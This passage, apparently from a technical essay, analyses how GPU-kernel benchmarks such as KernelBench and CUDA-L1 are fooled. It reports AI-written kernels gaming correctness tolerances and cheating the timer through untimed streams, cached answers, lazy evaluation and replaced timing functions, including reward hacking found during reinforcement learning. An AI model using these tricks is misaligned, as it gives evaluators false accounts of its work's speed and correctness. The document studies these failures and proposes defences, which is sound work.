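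KernelBench has since cut the tolerance to 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers but still uses 0.01 for 16-bit ones. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, checked the first 60 tasks of Level 1 and found that an all-zero output passes four of them at 0.01 and two at 0.0001. Softmax is the worst case because its outputs must add up to 1 across a row of 393,216 numbers, so the average output is about 0.0000025.

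Two kernels in Agarwal and colleagues' own results had passed this way. One split each row into 384 pieces and applied a separate softmax to each, so the row added up to 384 instead of 1. Its outputs were hundreds of times too large but, at around 0.001, still far below the tolerance. The kernel scored 1.74x, and they treated it as their best result for two days. The other wrote only 0.3% of its output and scored 283x, which they investigated because the speed was physically impossible. The first kernel is more worrying because its speedup was plausible. Both came from ordinary sampling, without any training or search that rewarded a high score.

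A tolerance of 0.0001 would have rejected the softmax in pieces but still accepted an output of zeros. Lowering the tolerance further would soon cause the check to reject correct outputs. *MKEvolve* (2026), a paper on a kernel-writing system, reports that the largest errors of correct 32-bit kernels ranged from about 0.000000004 for a softmax to 0.001 for a convolution. Any single tolerance that accepts the convolution will also accept zeros for the softmax. In 16-bit arithmetic, a fixed tolerance of 0.001 rejected every correct output of an attention block, and a tolerance of 0.01 missed two of five bugs.

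The right tolerance also depends on the data. Shi simulated correct versions of one normalization kernel and found that they needed a tolerance of 0.00625 on ordinary random inputs and 0.125 on nearly degenerate ones. Choosing a tolerance is also difficult for handwritten kernels. One test in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, allowed errors of 0.5 and missed a wrong memory offset that corrupted outputs.

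A stricter tolerance can raise the reported speedup. When Zhang and colleagues tightened theirs from 0.001 to 0.0001, GPT-5.5's correctness rate on Level 1 fell from 99% to 83%, but its average speedup over the tasks it passed rose from 0.90x to 1.25x. They explain that the stricter test mostly removed operations that sum very many numbers, where correct kernels have larger rounding errors and tend to be slow.

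A better check measures the error relative to the size of the answers. Agarwal and colleagues require the overall error to be below 2% of the output's overall magnitude, which rejects both of their false softmax kernels. Even people who know about this flaw can reproduce it. When Agarwal and colleagues first drafted their 12-task benchmark, one task had a largest output of 0.0125, barely above the tolerance, and they had to rescale its data.

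### METR's filters

METR's February 2025 review of KernelBench removed tasks on which a pass meant little. METR gives the number as 45 of the 250, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab as 43, and Lange and colleagues as "approximately 40". The lab lists five criteria:

| METR removed a task if | Why a pass means little |
|---|---|
| Its outputs were around 0.01 or smaller | Zeros are within the tolerance |
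| Its outputs hardly varied between random seeds | A program can return a stored answer |
| Its output was uniform along a whole axis | A program can compute one slice and copy it |
| Its operations simplified to a constant | A program doesn't need to read the input |
| It was a recurrent network that kept its state between calls | The answer depends on earlier calls as well as on the input |

The fourth criterion covers the mean of a softmax, which depends only on how many numbers there are. The last criterion concerns networks that read a sequence step by step and carry a memory, called the hidden state, from one step to the next. If the reference starts a test with leftover state from an earlier call and the candidate starts fresh, their outputs can disagree even though both are correct. This filter therefore keeps correct kernels from being rejected as well as stopping bad ones from passing.

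*Optimizing PyTorch Inference with LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), which used METR's version of the benchmark, reports that METR also dropped Level 4, whose tasks rely on large outside code libraries, and added a Level 5. The new tasks average 493 lines of code.

The number of tasks that should be removed is debatable. *KernelFoundry* (2026), another paper on kernel search, objects to Lange and colleagues' version of the third criterion because an axis may have only two entries, which can easily be close together by chance. It also reports no problems with kernels for such tasks. Applying only the criteria for small outputs, low variation between seeds and weak dependence on the input would keep 223 of the 250 tasks. The objection is reasonable, but the absence of observed problems is weak evidence because the kernels passed the same check whose reliability is in doubt.

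### What KernelBench v0.1 repaired and kept

The Stanford lab took a more conservative approach than METR. In KernelBench v0.1, it replaced tasks only when it couldn't repair them. It kept some tasks that METR had flagged, including ones with redundant operations or with large reductions, which combine many numbers into a few. The lab reasoned that real networks contain such steps, as when a classifier reduces an image to a handful of scores, and that some of them test useful edge cases.

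On Level 1, the lab repaired loss functions, which measure how far a network's predictions are from the right answers, and removed multiplications that had shrunk outputs almost to zero. It also replaced two tasks, a product of many numbers and a loss based on cosine similarity. On Level 2, it reordered operations that cancelled each other out. One faulty pattern was a softmax of a single value, as in the task behind Sakana's 124x kernel. On Level 3, recurrent networks now take their hidden state as an input and return it as an output, so no hidden state carries over unseen between calls.

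The lab also added a function called `rand_mix`, which draws test inputs from several distributions. Some are symmetric around zero, some produce occasional extreme values, and others are strictly positive. Any distribution that includes negative numbers would have exposed the false ReLU. But `rand_mix` is optional, and the ReLU task that Zhang and colleagues print does not use it. That task draws its inputs between 0 and 1, although the lab describes the default as a normal distribution, half of whose values are negative.

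Other faults also remained after the revision. Zhang and colleagues appear to have used the enlarged v0.1 tasks, judging by the size of the ReLU input, and they still found three Level 2 tasks whose output is always zero. Enlarging the tasks probably made the softmax problem worse, since a longer row has smaller outputs.

Keeping large reductions can let wrong kernels pass, as happened with one written by Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The task takes a table of 32,768 by 32,768 predictions and a list of 32,768 targets, each either 1 or −1. It multiplies every prediction by the target for its column, subtracts the result from 1, sets negative values to zero and averages the whole table. Kimi's kernel used the target for the row instead. Almost every term could be wrong, but the average over a billion random terms came out nearly the same, so the kernel passed all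 four hidden tests with a speedup of 8.3x.

On the standard inputs, a program could do even less work and almost certainly pass at a tolerance of 0.01 by returning 1 without reading anything. The predictions average 0.5 and the targets are about half positive and half negative, so the final answer is always close to 1. Kimi's kernel did read its data, and the harness should have rejected it, but its speed may be mostly genuine because a version with the right targets would probably run about as fast.

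### When the constant is the right answer

The three Level 2 tasks with zero output test the definition in the opposite case, where an array of zeros is the correct answer. The simplest task replaces all positive numbers with zero near the end and then does the same to all negative numbers, so only zeros remain. GPT-5.5 returned an array of zeros for each task and scored 235x, 71x and 34x.

For the task just described, zeros are the right output for every input, so the kernel is correct and should pass hidden tests too. Its speedup is also real and would remain after careful remeasurement.

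But it shows almost nothing about skill at writing kernels, which consists of dividing work among thousands of threads and keeping data in fast memory. An array of zeros requires neither, and PyTorch can create one with a single command. Dividing each reference's time by the reported speedup shows that all three candidates took between 0.01 and 0.02 milliseconds. The references took between 0.386 and 4.27 milliseconds, so the speedups mostly measure how much pointless work each task contained.

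Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5.5 showed it could analyse a specification and simplify it. Programmers value that ability, and it can save real time in a network that somebody uses, but nobody needs a network whose output ignores its input. Zhang and colleagues excluded the three zero tasks but kept three others on which algebra gave speedups above 10x, since the outputs of those still depend on the data. That seems the right criterion. Compared with a result of 1x on each, the three zero tasks alone would raise a geometric mean over 100 tasks by about 14%.

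One of the three is less clear-cut than Zhang and colleagues suggest. It applies group normalization, which shifts each group of values to average zero, and then takes the mean of the result. They count this as zero for any input and any weights. But PyTorch's group normalization normally ends by multiplying each channel by a learned weight and adding a learned bias. The shortcut works here only because the benchmark uses untrained networks, where the weight is 1 and the bias is 0 whatever the random seed. After training, the mean would generally no longer be zero, and a kernel that returned zeros would be wrong.

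They may also be too harsh in classing another kernel as a hack. The task is a running product along rows of 32,768 numbers, again drawn between 0 and 1. The product shrinks so quickly that within about 150 steps it is too small for the number format and becomes exactly zero. GPT-5.5's kernel fills the output with zeros in advance and stops multiplying once the product reaches zero. Zero times any finite number is zero, so the answer is right unless the row contains an infinity or an invalid value further on. But most of the 4.3x speedup would probably disappear on data whose product stays away from zero, because the kernel would have to do all the multiplications.

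## Correct answers whose running time is not fully measured

A kernel can compute the right answer and still get a false speedup if the timer misses some of its work, since the harness then divides by a time that is too short. Hidden tests and tighter tolerances can't catch this because the output is correct.

Some of the work may run on a different queue from the one being timed, before the timer starts, or after it stops. The candidate may also change the timer itself. In Sakana's case, by contrast, the timer was accurate but the answer had come from the reference.

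### How a GPU timer can miss a whole job

GPU kernels run asynchronously, meaning the main program doesn't wait for them to finish and can prepare the next ones in the meantime. A timer in the main program might therefore record 0.02 milliseconds whether a kernel takes 1 millisecond or 50.

KernelBench avoids this by placing a start marker, the candidate's work, and an end marker in the GPU's own queue. The GPU records the time when it reaches each marker. Because it handles a queue in order, it can't reach the end marker before it has finished the work ahead of it.

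That order holds only within one queue, or stream. Programmers use several streams for good reasons, such as copying the next batch of data while the GPU works on the current one. The main stream waits for the others only if the program makes it.

Suppose the reference takes 5 ms, and the candidate does an equally slow job on a second stream:

```
TIME       MAIN STREAM                    SECOND STREAM
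0.00 ms    start marker
0.02 ms                                   5 ms job begins
0.05 ms    end marker                     (still running)
5.02 ms                                   job ends

Recorded time: 0.05 ms     Reported speedup: 5 / 0.05 = 100x
```

*CUDA-L1* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) quotes the original KernelBench timing code, which waits for the whole GPU only after queuing the end marker. The job therefore finishes before the program continues, and its output can be correct, but the recorded time is still 0.05 ms.

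The remedy is to make the main stream wait before it reaches the end marker:

```
TIME       MAIN STREAM                    SECOND STREAM
0.00 ms    start marker
0.02 ms                                   5 ms job begins
0.05 ms    waits for the second stream    (still running)
5.02 ms    end marker                     job ends

Recorded time: 5.02 ms     Reported speedup: 5 / 5.02 = 1.0x
```

Li and colleagues' repaired code waits for every new stream the candidate creates, so the harness must be able to identify those streams. Waiting for the entire GPU to finish before queuing the end marker would remove that requirement, but it would add a small delay to every measurement, which matters on tasks that last only microseconds.

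The uncorrected candidate would be unsafe in a real program because the next operation would normally run on the main stream and could start reading the output while the second stream was still writing it. A properly written candidate includes its own wait, so KernelBench's original timer would measure its running time correctly. The missing wait causes both the false speedup and the defect. The wait is easy to forget, so its absence doesn't prove that the model was trying to exploit the timer.

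Some evaluators exclude such kernels instead of timing them properly. METR, for example, removed 17 solutions that used CUDA streams. This is safe for a study meant to report a cautious average, but it can also discard legitimate kernels.

### Work before and after the timed interval

A candidate can also return before it has given the GPU any work. It returns an object that stores the input and a description of the calculation, rather than an array of numbers. The calculation runs only when the harness reads the values to compare them with the reference, after the timer has stopped. The comparison succeeds because the values are correct.

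This is deferred, or lazy, evaluation, which has legitimate uses. A library that postpones its calculations can combine several of them or skip those whose results nobody reads. In a benchmark, however, it moves the work out of the timed interval. Waiting for every stream to finish before stopping the timer doesn't help, because the work hasn't been submitted to any of them yet.

A harness can require the candidate to return an ordinary PyTorch array with its numbers already in GPU memory. This check has to be strict, because Python lets a programmer define a type that passes for an ordinary array but behaves differently when read. The harness could instead read the whole output before it stops the timer. That would be harder to get around, but it would add the same reading time to both the baseline and the candidate, which would make real speedups look smaller.

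Caching lets a candidate do the work before timing starts. Harnesses often run a candidate a few times to warm up and then time it a hundred times, all on the same input. The candidate can compute the answer in the first warm-up run, store it, and return the stored copy in every timed run. The copy is always correct because the input never changes. If the calculation takes 5 ms and finding the stored copy takes 0.01 ms, the harness reports a 500x speedup.

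To use a stored answer, the program has to recognise the input. Comparing a billion numbers with a billion earlier ones would take a long time, so the kernels that Li and colleagues found compared only the input's address in memory. But PyTorch reuses freed memory, so a new input can have the same address as an earlier one, and the kernel then returns the earlier input's answer. The correctness check should reject that answer, and Li and colleagues report that it usually would, but in a few cases the old and new answers were close enough to fall within the check's tolerance. Those cases were probably tasks of the kind METR filtered out, where the output hardly depends on the input. On such tasks the kernel's answer is wrong, and the time taken to compute it is not measured.

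An evaluator can defeat this kind of cache by writing new numbers into the same block of memory before each timed run and checking the outputs afterwards. The correct answer changes while the address stays the same, so a stored answer fails the check. The write has to finish before the timer starts, or the measured time will include it.

Repeated inputs can also make legitimate kernels look faster than they are. GPUs keep recently used data in a small, fast memory called the L2 cache, and part of the input may still be there when the next run begins. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from NVIDIA, clears this cache as part of its evaluation. It also fixes the GPU's clock frequency, which otherwise varies and makes timings less steady. Neither measure would stop a candidate from storing finished answers.

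Replacing the timing function is the most direct method. The harness and the candidate often run in the same Python process, and Python lets code replace functions that other code uses. A candidate could swap the function that reports elapsed time for one that always returns 0.05 ms. It could also replace the function that waits for the GPU with one that does nothing. The false timer produces a speedup only if the harness has already timed the baseline or the replacement affects the candidate alone. Otherwise, both times would be 0.05 ms and the speedup would be 1x.

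When a candidate alters the timer, an ordinary bug is an unlikely explanation, since matrix multiplication code doesn't need to change a timer. As a defense, the harness can save its own copies of the timing functions before it loads the candidate. Lin and colleagues also run candidates in separate processes and check their code for common tricks without executing it; they flagged 14.5% of agent submissions for some form of reward hacking. A separate process protects results the harness has already stored, but it doesn't by itself protect a timer that runs in the same process as the candidate.

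### CUDA-L1 and the 18x speedup

CUDA-L1, which the DeepReinforce team presented in July 2025, shows how often timing errors can turn up when a model trains on the score. The team fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3 on 2,105 working kernels that six language models had written for KernelBench's tasks, then trained it on working kernels it had written itself. Only the last stage, reinforcement learning, rewarded speed.

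In that stage, each prompt included two earlier kernels with their speedups. The model had to explain why one was faster before writing a new kernel. The new kernel's score determined how training changed the model's parameters and affected whether the kernel appeared as an example in later prompts, so a false speedup could influence the model in both ways.

In the first implementation, 82 of the 250 kernels put work on extra streams that the timer didn't cover. The mean measured speedup across all 250 was 18x. Li and colleagues call this figure "entirely artificial" in their introduction, which seems too strong if the timer measured the other 168 kernels correctly. If those 168 averaged 3x, for example, the 82 must have averaged about 49x.

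Li and colleagues concluded that prompt instructions would not be enough to stop the use of extra streams, so they changed the timing code. They also found the caching described above, and kernels that reduced the task's settings, such as the batch size (the number of examples the program handles at once). The timer can be accurate when a kernel reduces these settings, but the kernel does less work than the baseline. The training prompt forbids both practices.

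The team also tried to limit the damage from faults it hadn't found yet. When a kernel's reward jumped, a second model, DeepSeek-R1, checked the code for signs of cheating. With each new kernel, it received the three most similar examples from a growing collection of known cases. Li and colleagues report that it identified reward hacking over 60% of the time. That is useful as a warning, but it can't replace a correct timer because it may miss more than a third of the cases.

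They also capped rewards during training, expressing each one as a number of standard deviations above or below the mean and cutting off anything beyond 1.5. A kernel with a false 100x speedup therefore couldn't dominate an update to the model, though the procedure would still reward it. They justify the choice of 1.5 by writing that a 1.5x speedup over PyTorch is already a significant achievement, but 1.5 standard deviations above the mean could correspond to almost any speedup.

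METR had already encountered the extra streams in its work on the same benchmark in February 2025. Li and colleagues' claim that developers can't anticipate reward hacks and discover them only during training is therefore a weak excuse in this case, though it may be true of hacks in general.

### Why more timing runs don't help

Averaging repeated runs reduces random noise, but not the error of a timer that misses the same work every time. The average of *n* runs is roughly

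$$\bar{t}_n = t_{\text{true}} - t_{\text{missed}} + \varepsilon_n, \qquad \text{sd}(\varepsilon_n) = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where *t*<sub>missed</sub> is the time that the timer leaves out and *σ* is the random variation of a single run. As *n* grows, the noise term *ε* shrinks towards zero, but the missed time stays the same.

In the two-stream example, the true time is 5.02 ms, but the timer records only 0.05 ms of it. If single readings of that 0.05 ms vary by 10%, the average of 100 runs has an uncertainty of about 1%, and the harness reports a speedup of 100x, give or take 1. With 10,000 runs, it reports 100x, give or take 0.1. The extra runs make the reported speedup look more trustworthy, although the true speedup is still 1x.

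Li and colleagues' timing procedure is unusually thorough. Each evaluation runs alone on a GPU for 30 minutes, enough for tens of thousands to a million rounds. Every round runs the reference and the candidate in random order. The procedure divides the results into seven groups, rejects the evaluation if the groups differ too much, and otherwise takes the median of their averages. If the speedup is above 3x, or more than twice the previous record, it repeats the test on another GPU of the same model and accepts the result only if the two results differ by less than 10%.

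These steps all address noise, which Li and colleagues say was large enough to destabilise training and occasionally produced false speedups on its own. None of them would reject a kernel that runs its work on an untimed stream. The kernel's seven groups would agree closely, and the second GPU would give the same false result because it would run the same code with the same timer.

A second measurement is more informative if it uses a different method. An evaluator could launch the candidate a thousand times, wait for the whole GPU to finish, and divide the total time by a thousand. A job that takes 5 ms would normally need about five seconds in total, whichever stream it used, unless several copies could run at once. This method wouldn't expose a candidate that returns a stored answer unless the evaluator also changed the input.

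### The corrected figures

The headline speedup in the current version of the paper is 3.12x, far below the 18x of the initial implementation. Both speedups appear to be relative to KernelBench's ordinary PyTorch code on an A100, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU. The drop doesn't measure the timing error exactly, because the 3.12x probably comes from kernels produced in later training rather than from retiming the original 250.

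Li and colleagues also report results against three other baselines. One is `torch.compile`, and another is the same compiler in a mode that reduces the cost of launching kernels. The third is CUDA Graph, which records a sequence of launches and replays it as a unit. These are their results on the A100:

| Baseline | Mean speedup | Median | Largest | Kernels more than 1% faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
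| Ordinary PyTorch | 3.12x | 1.42x | 120x | 226 of 250 |
| `torch.compile` | 2.77x | 1.72x | 69x | 203 of 250 |
| `torch.compile`, reduced overhead | 2.88x | 1.67x | 80x | 200 of 250 |
| CUDA Graph | 2.81x | 1.20x | 98x | 147 of 229 |

The same kernels, which the training had optimized for the A100, had a mean speedup of 3.85x over ordinary PyTorch on an H100. The mean was higher than on the A100, but the median fell to 1.32x. The largest speedup on the H100 was 368x, and without that one kernel the mean would be about 2.4x.

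The current text also contains two versions of the comparison with other models. CUDA-L1 has 240 kernels faster than PyTorch in one version and 226 in the other, which counts only improvements of more than 1%. But for the model before reinforcement learning, the count rises under the stricter rule, from 165 to 175. That can't happen if both counts use the same measurements, so one of them is wrong or comes from a different set of runs. The discrepancy doesn't affect the 3.12x figure, but it is a reason to treat the smaller comparisons in the paper with some caution.

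Ten tasks account for about 43% of the total speedup behind the 3.12x mean, and the other 240 average about 1.9x. The largest result, 120x, is on a chain that begins with a 3D convolution and limits the values from above and below just before a final dropout step, which sets random values to zero. This seems to be one of the tasks whose correct output is always all zeros. The second largest, 64x, is on multiplication by a diagonal matrix. Another of the ten, at 14.5x, takes a mean and then a softmax, a pattern that the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab later repaired because it produces only ones. A correct timer would still show all three speedups if the kernels skip the unnecessary work.

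## Exploit, unfair comparison or legitimate optimization

A kernel can pass a sound correctness check and be timed accurately, yet show a speedup that no user would see because the baseline was slower than the software people already run. Or the speedup may be real but hold only for one input size. A large speedup alone doesn't show which of these happened.

A workable test is whether a user with the stated task and ordinary settings would still get the gain. The stated task is the operation on the inputs its description allows, at the accuracy it requires. Ordinary settings are what a competent user would already have, such as current libraries and documented options that take one line to turn on. With an exploit, this user gets wrong answers or waits longer than the reported time. With an unfair comparison, the answers are right, but the user already had most of the speed. With a legitimate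 but narrow optimization, the user keeps the gain as long as the conditions it depends on hold.

For a correct kernel, the reported speedup is a product of three factors:

$$\frac{t_{\text{baseline}}}{t_{\text{measured}}} = \frac{t_{\text{baseline}}}{t_{\text{ordinary}}} \times \frac{t_{\text{ordinary}}}{t_{\text{true}}} \times \frac{t_{\text{true}}}{t_{\text{measured}}}$$

A reported speedup is the product of three factors: how much slower the benchmark's baseline is than ordinary settings, how much faster the candidate is than those settings, and the timing error. Suppose a matrix multiplication takes 8 ms in the baseline and 2 ms with a faster setting that most users turn on. A candidate that also takes 2 ms scores 4x only because the baseline is slow, and most users gain nothing from it.

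*RealisticTritonBench* (2026) comes close to applying this criterion directly. It runs kernels written in Triton, a Python-based kernel language, inside a complete language-model framework and measures how long the user waits for the first token and for each later one. Work hidden on a second stream therefore either adds to the wait or corrupts the model's answers. The method still needs a fair baseline, since a slow framework would make any replacement look good.

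### KernelBench-Verified

In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues at Meta and Stanford measured the effects of exploits and of the baseline separately. They gave seven models the standard KernelBench prompt, took five samples per task and kept the fastest correct one. All kernels ran on NVIDIA H200 GPUs. They first corrected the PyTorch baseline by turning on TF32, the faster and less precise mode for matrix multiplication. They then tested correctness on four sets of inputs: the originals, and the originals tripled, divided by 100, and with their signs reversed. They discarded any kernel that failed on any set and used the next-fastest sample that passed, if there was one. They measured speed only on the original inputs.

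GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43x under the standard protocol to 0.88x with both corrections. The averages are geometric means, so a 2x result and a 0.5x result cancel out. The other six models ended between 0.47x and 0.80x, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of them.

| GPT-5.5 | Standard protocol | One correction | Both corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, single operations | 1.37x | 1.17x (hidden tests) | 0.90x |
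| Level 2, chains of operations | 1.67x | 0.88x (TF32 baseline) | 0.85x |

The levels differ because TF32 speeds up matrix multiplication, which dominates many of the chains in Level 2. It does not speed up the activations and loss functions that make up much of Level 1, and these simple operations are also the easiest to fake.

The corrections multiply, so their shares of the loss have to be calculated with logarithms. Hidden tests account for about 38% of the loss at Level 1 and 5% at Level 2. The pooled averages imply that Level 3 fell from roughly 1.15x to 0.92x. Across all levels, hidden tests account for between about a sixth and a quarter of GPT-5.5's total loss, depending on how much of the Level 3 drop they caused. The rest, at least about three quarters, came from the comparison.

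The exploits account for an even smaller share, because hidden tests also reject code with unintentional bugs, such as the unstable variance formula. The false ReLU exploit alone explains more than a third of what the hidden tests removed at Level 1, because a single 374x result raises a geometric mean over 100 tasks by about 6%.

Counting tasks instead of averaging speedups makes exploits look more important. Across the seven models, the baseline correction alone affected 53 of the 250 tasks, hidden tests alone affected 29, and both affected 6. A task counted as affected by the baseline correction if at least one model's speedup fell by half or more. Elsewhere, Zhang and colleagues appear to give the same count for tasks whose baseline became more than 1.5 times faster, a weaker condition, so the 53 is approximate.

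No model beats PyTorch on average, but results vary a lot between tasks. GPT-5.5 beat the TF32 baseline on 65% of the Level 2 tasks. For the mean to be only 0.85x, its slower kernels must have averaged about 0.6x or worse. A developer can use the faster kernels and keep PyTorch for the rest, so the average understates how useful the model is to someone who measures before deploying. However, a faster kernel is useless if it doesn't fit in GPU memory, and about 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels had higher peak memory use than PyTorch.

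### Is TF32 the right baseline for a 32-bit task?

A standard 32-bit number has 23 bits for its significant digits, enough for about seven decimal digits. TF32 has 8 bits for the exponent, 10 for the significant digits and 1 for the sign, according to MONAI's *Precision and Accelerating*, a guide for users of a medical-imaging library. These add up to 19 bits, which is probably where Zhang and colleagues got their "19-bit mantissa". With 10 bits for the significant digits, the next number after 1 is about 1.001, so multiplying 1 by 1.0001 gives exactly 1.

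PyTorch once used TF32 for matrix multiplication by default on GPUs that support it, which led to a stream of bug reports. *PyTorch and TensorFloat32* lists users who multiplied by an identity matrix and got different numbers back. TF32 could also degrade physics models, which have to respect conservation laws, and chemistry models, which have to give stable results when a molecule rotates. Performance teams at Meta were puzzled by supposedly 32-bit operations that ran faster than the GPU's 32-bit peak. After consulting NVIDIA, PyTorch's developers turned the mode off by default, mainly so that users would know which arithmetic they were getting.

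That history is a good argument against treating TF32 as equivalent to 32-bit arithmetic. But PyTorch's current documentation, *Numerical accuracy* (2026), recommends turning it on for networks that don't need full precision, and reports that most train equally well with it. PyTorch also leaves TF32 on by default for convolutions. Unless KernelBench's harness changes that setting, the original baseline already used TF32 for some operations and full precision for others.

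Zhang and colleagues justify their choice by the performance practitioners get on modern hardware. A kernel that switches to TF32 internally appears much faster than a full-precision baseline, although the user could have had the same speed from one line of PyTorch. This argument is convincing for such kernels. They deserve no credit for the change of precision, because a user who can accept TF32 already had the gain available, and for a user who can't, the kernel hasn't done the stated task. The same reasoning covers a kernel that silently converts its inputs to a 16-bit format.

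A kernel that keeps full precision would be at a disadvantage against a TF32 baseline, which does easier arithmetic. The fairest rule would be to compare each kernel with PyTorch at the precision the kernel uses. That means inspecting every kernel, because KernelBench's tolerance is often too loose to distinguish the two precisions. If an evaluator has to choose a single baseline, TF32 seems better for ordinary neural networks and full precision for scientific code.

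Two of the study's examples suggest that the correction is too large for some kernels. In one, GPT-5.5 left a matrix multiplication to cuBLAS, the NVIDIA library that PyTorch itself calls, and fused the four steps after it. The kernel scored 0.21x. Zhang and colleagues explain that the multiplication took about 0.8 ms of the baseline's 0.95 ms, so fusing the rest could save little. That would explain a score near 1x, but 0.21x means the kernel took about 4.5 ms. In the other, Gemini 3 Flash stored a network's weights in transposed form and otherwise called PyTorch's ordinary multiplication. It scored 0.26x, although the paper describes the multiplication as equally fast.

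Both results would make sense if TF32 was on for the baseline and off for the candidate. This could easily happen, because the protocol substitutes a new baseline time and needs no other change to the harness. But PyTorch's TF32 switch is global, so a user who turned it on would speed up both programs. If this explanation is right, some of the kernels that seem to run at a quarter of PyTorch's speed would roughly match it in practice, and 0.88x is too low. According to the limitations section, the correction penalizes models for delegating work to cuBLAS, and this is intended.

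The study also tested BF16, a 16-bit format that avoids the problem because PyTorch uses the fast Tensor Cores for it without any special setting. GPT-5.5 averaged 1.63x on Level 2 and 1.12x on Level 3, but still only 0.90x on Level 1. Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to faster multiplication, which makes memory traffic a larger share of the running time, so fusion can save more. That is probably part of the reason, and equal settings on both sides may be another. The averages cover only correct kernels, and the share of Level 2 tasks with a correct kernel fell from 99% to 84.5%, so the 1.63x may also be higher because some difficult tasks dropped out.

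### Shapes, libraries, redundant steps and short tasks

A kernel written for one input shape passes the criterion if the task specifies that shape. GPT-5.5's loop over exactly 64 channels is an example, and a user whose network has 64 channels keeps the 2.2x speedup. Another GPT-5.5 kernel, for a vision transformer, is more doubtful. It fixes an inner loop at 128 steps because the test sets the network's width to 128, but the reference code's default width is 512. If a user kept the default, the kernel would add only the first quarter of the terms in each sum and give no error message.

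Calling an existing library usually breaks the benchmark's rules without producing a spurious speedup. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab lists kernels that call PyTorch or cuBLAS among common reward hacks, but with equal settings their speedup is about 1x, as with the copying kernel in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*. If a model finds a faster library than the one PyTorch uses, its user saves time. An expert would usually leave a large matrix multiplication to cuBLAS, so banning all library calls would reward worse engineering.

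*CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for neural-network chips (NPUs), makes a sensible compromise. It bars a submission from passing the operation to an existing implementation, but allows low-level building blocks inside the submitted kernel. Its harness also requires evidence that the submitted kernel did the measured work.

Redundant steps are harder to judge, because the criterion depends on whether anyone would have the task in practice. One Level 2 chain averages an image over its height and width, then takes the same average again, which changes nothing. GPT-5.5 also worked out that it could get the average of a convolution's output from the sums of the filter and the input, without carrying out the convolution, and its kernel was more than ten times faster. Someone who had really written that network would keep the whole gain. But a careful programmer would have deleted the second average,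 so part of any speedup comes from the original code being carelessly written. The multiplication by a diagonal matrix is a clearer case. The obvious way to write it in PyTorch already scales the rows directly, so the large speedup comes from an unfair comparison.

With very short tasks, the cost of starting kernels can produce a speedup that is real at one size and vanishes at another. Spector, Juravsky and colleagues, in *Look Ma, No Bubbles! Designing a Low-Latency Megakernel for Llama-1B*, measured this cost at about 2.1 microseconds per kernel on an H100, or 1.3 with CUDA Graph. Suppose a chain has five steps and PyTorch starts a kernel for each. Leaving aside any saving in memory traffic, fusing them has this effect:

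| Work per step | Five kernels | One fused kernel | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 microsecond | 15.5 microseconds | 7.1 microseconds | 2.2x |
| 1,000 microseconds | 5,010.5 microseconds | 5,002.1 microseconds | 1.002x |

The 2.2x speedup helps someone who runs the small version thousands of times a second, as happens when a chatbot serves one person, but not someone who runs the large version. Spector and colleagues merged about a hundred kernels of a small Llama model into one and generated text over 1.5 times faster than SGLang, a widely used inference program, even with SGLang's CUDA Graph and compilation turned on. People wrote that kernel, but an AI system that did the same would deserve credit for the speedup.

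For KernelBench v0.1, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab aimed for each task to take 1 to 15 ms on an H100. That range makes the benchmark a better test of how well a kernel computes, but it excludes settings where saving a few microseconds matters.

### The audit of the surviving kernels

After both corrections, Zhang and colleagues had 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch. They gave the code of each to two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, with the reference implementation and the measured speedup. Neither model objected to 405 of them. Both flagged the same six, and the researchers then reviewed those by hand:

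| Task | Written by | Speedup | Reason for the flag | Verdict by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge loss | Kimi K2.6 | 8.3x | Uses the target for the row, not the column | Exploit |
| Running product | GPT-5.5 | 4.3x | Stops when the product reaches zero | Exploit |
| Chain with 64 channels | GPT-5.5 | 2.2x | Fixed loop length | Legitimate |
| Vision transformer | GPT-5.5 | 1.7x | Fixed loop length | Legitimate |
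| NetVLAD, which summarizes image features | Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1x | Replaces a normalization with a constant | Exploit |
| Six-layer LSTM, a recurrent network | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.0x | Starts from zeros, not random values | Exploit |

The paper sometimes calls all six "residual hacks", but by its own review only four were, and even four may be too many. The NetVLAD kernel follows a step that scales each of 32 vectors to length 1. Joined together, they have length √32, so dividing by √32 gives the right answer unless one of the vectors is zero. That is a reasonable simplification with an unhandled edge case. The LSTM kernel gains 2%, and its reference draws random starting values, so even two runs of the reference can differ. Of the four, only Kimi's hinge loss would regularly give wrong answers on ordinary data.

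However, the count leaves out some kernels that seem to be wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone flagged eight, which Zhang and colleagues describe as incorrect simplifications of transposed convolutions whose errors happened to stay within the tolerance. The mistakes may not be deliberate, but a user would get a kernel that computes the wrong function. GPT-5.5 alone flagged 34, mostly for how they handle edge cases such as invalid numbers.

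The audit also seems to cover only part of the results. According to the appendix, the 453 kernels came from five models, but the leaderboard's percentages imply more than 750 winning kernels across all seven. The 0.9% exploit rate applies to the audited kernels.

For the four tasks with exploits, the researchers removed the input-generating code and the test sizes from the prompt and asked for new kernels. None of the new kernels had the old faults. This fits the researchers' view that the models had exploited what they knew about the test data. But they didn't also ask for new kernels with the original prompt, and a fresh attempt might have avoided the faults anyway.

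Each model in the study answered a single prompt, without compiler errors, timing profiles or a chance to revise. The 0.88x figure is therefore weak evidence about agents that spend hours improving one kernel. Such agents would probably write faster code. They could also adapt to the hidden tests if they learned which ones they had failed, and the four transformations are simple enough to guess. Input shapes stayed fixed, and the study covered only the forward pass on one type of GPU. Its baseline was PyTorch's ordinary mode. Zhang and colleagues avoided `torch.compile` because it fails on some programs and because they wanted to correct the existing protocol. They expect it would have made the models look worse on Levels 2 and 3.

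### AI-written kernels that beat strong baselines

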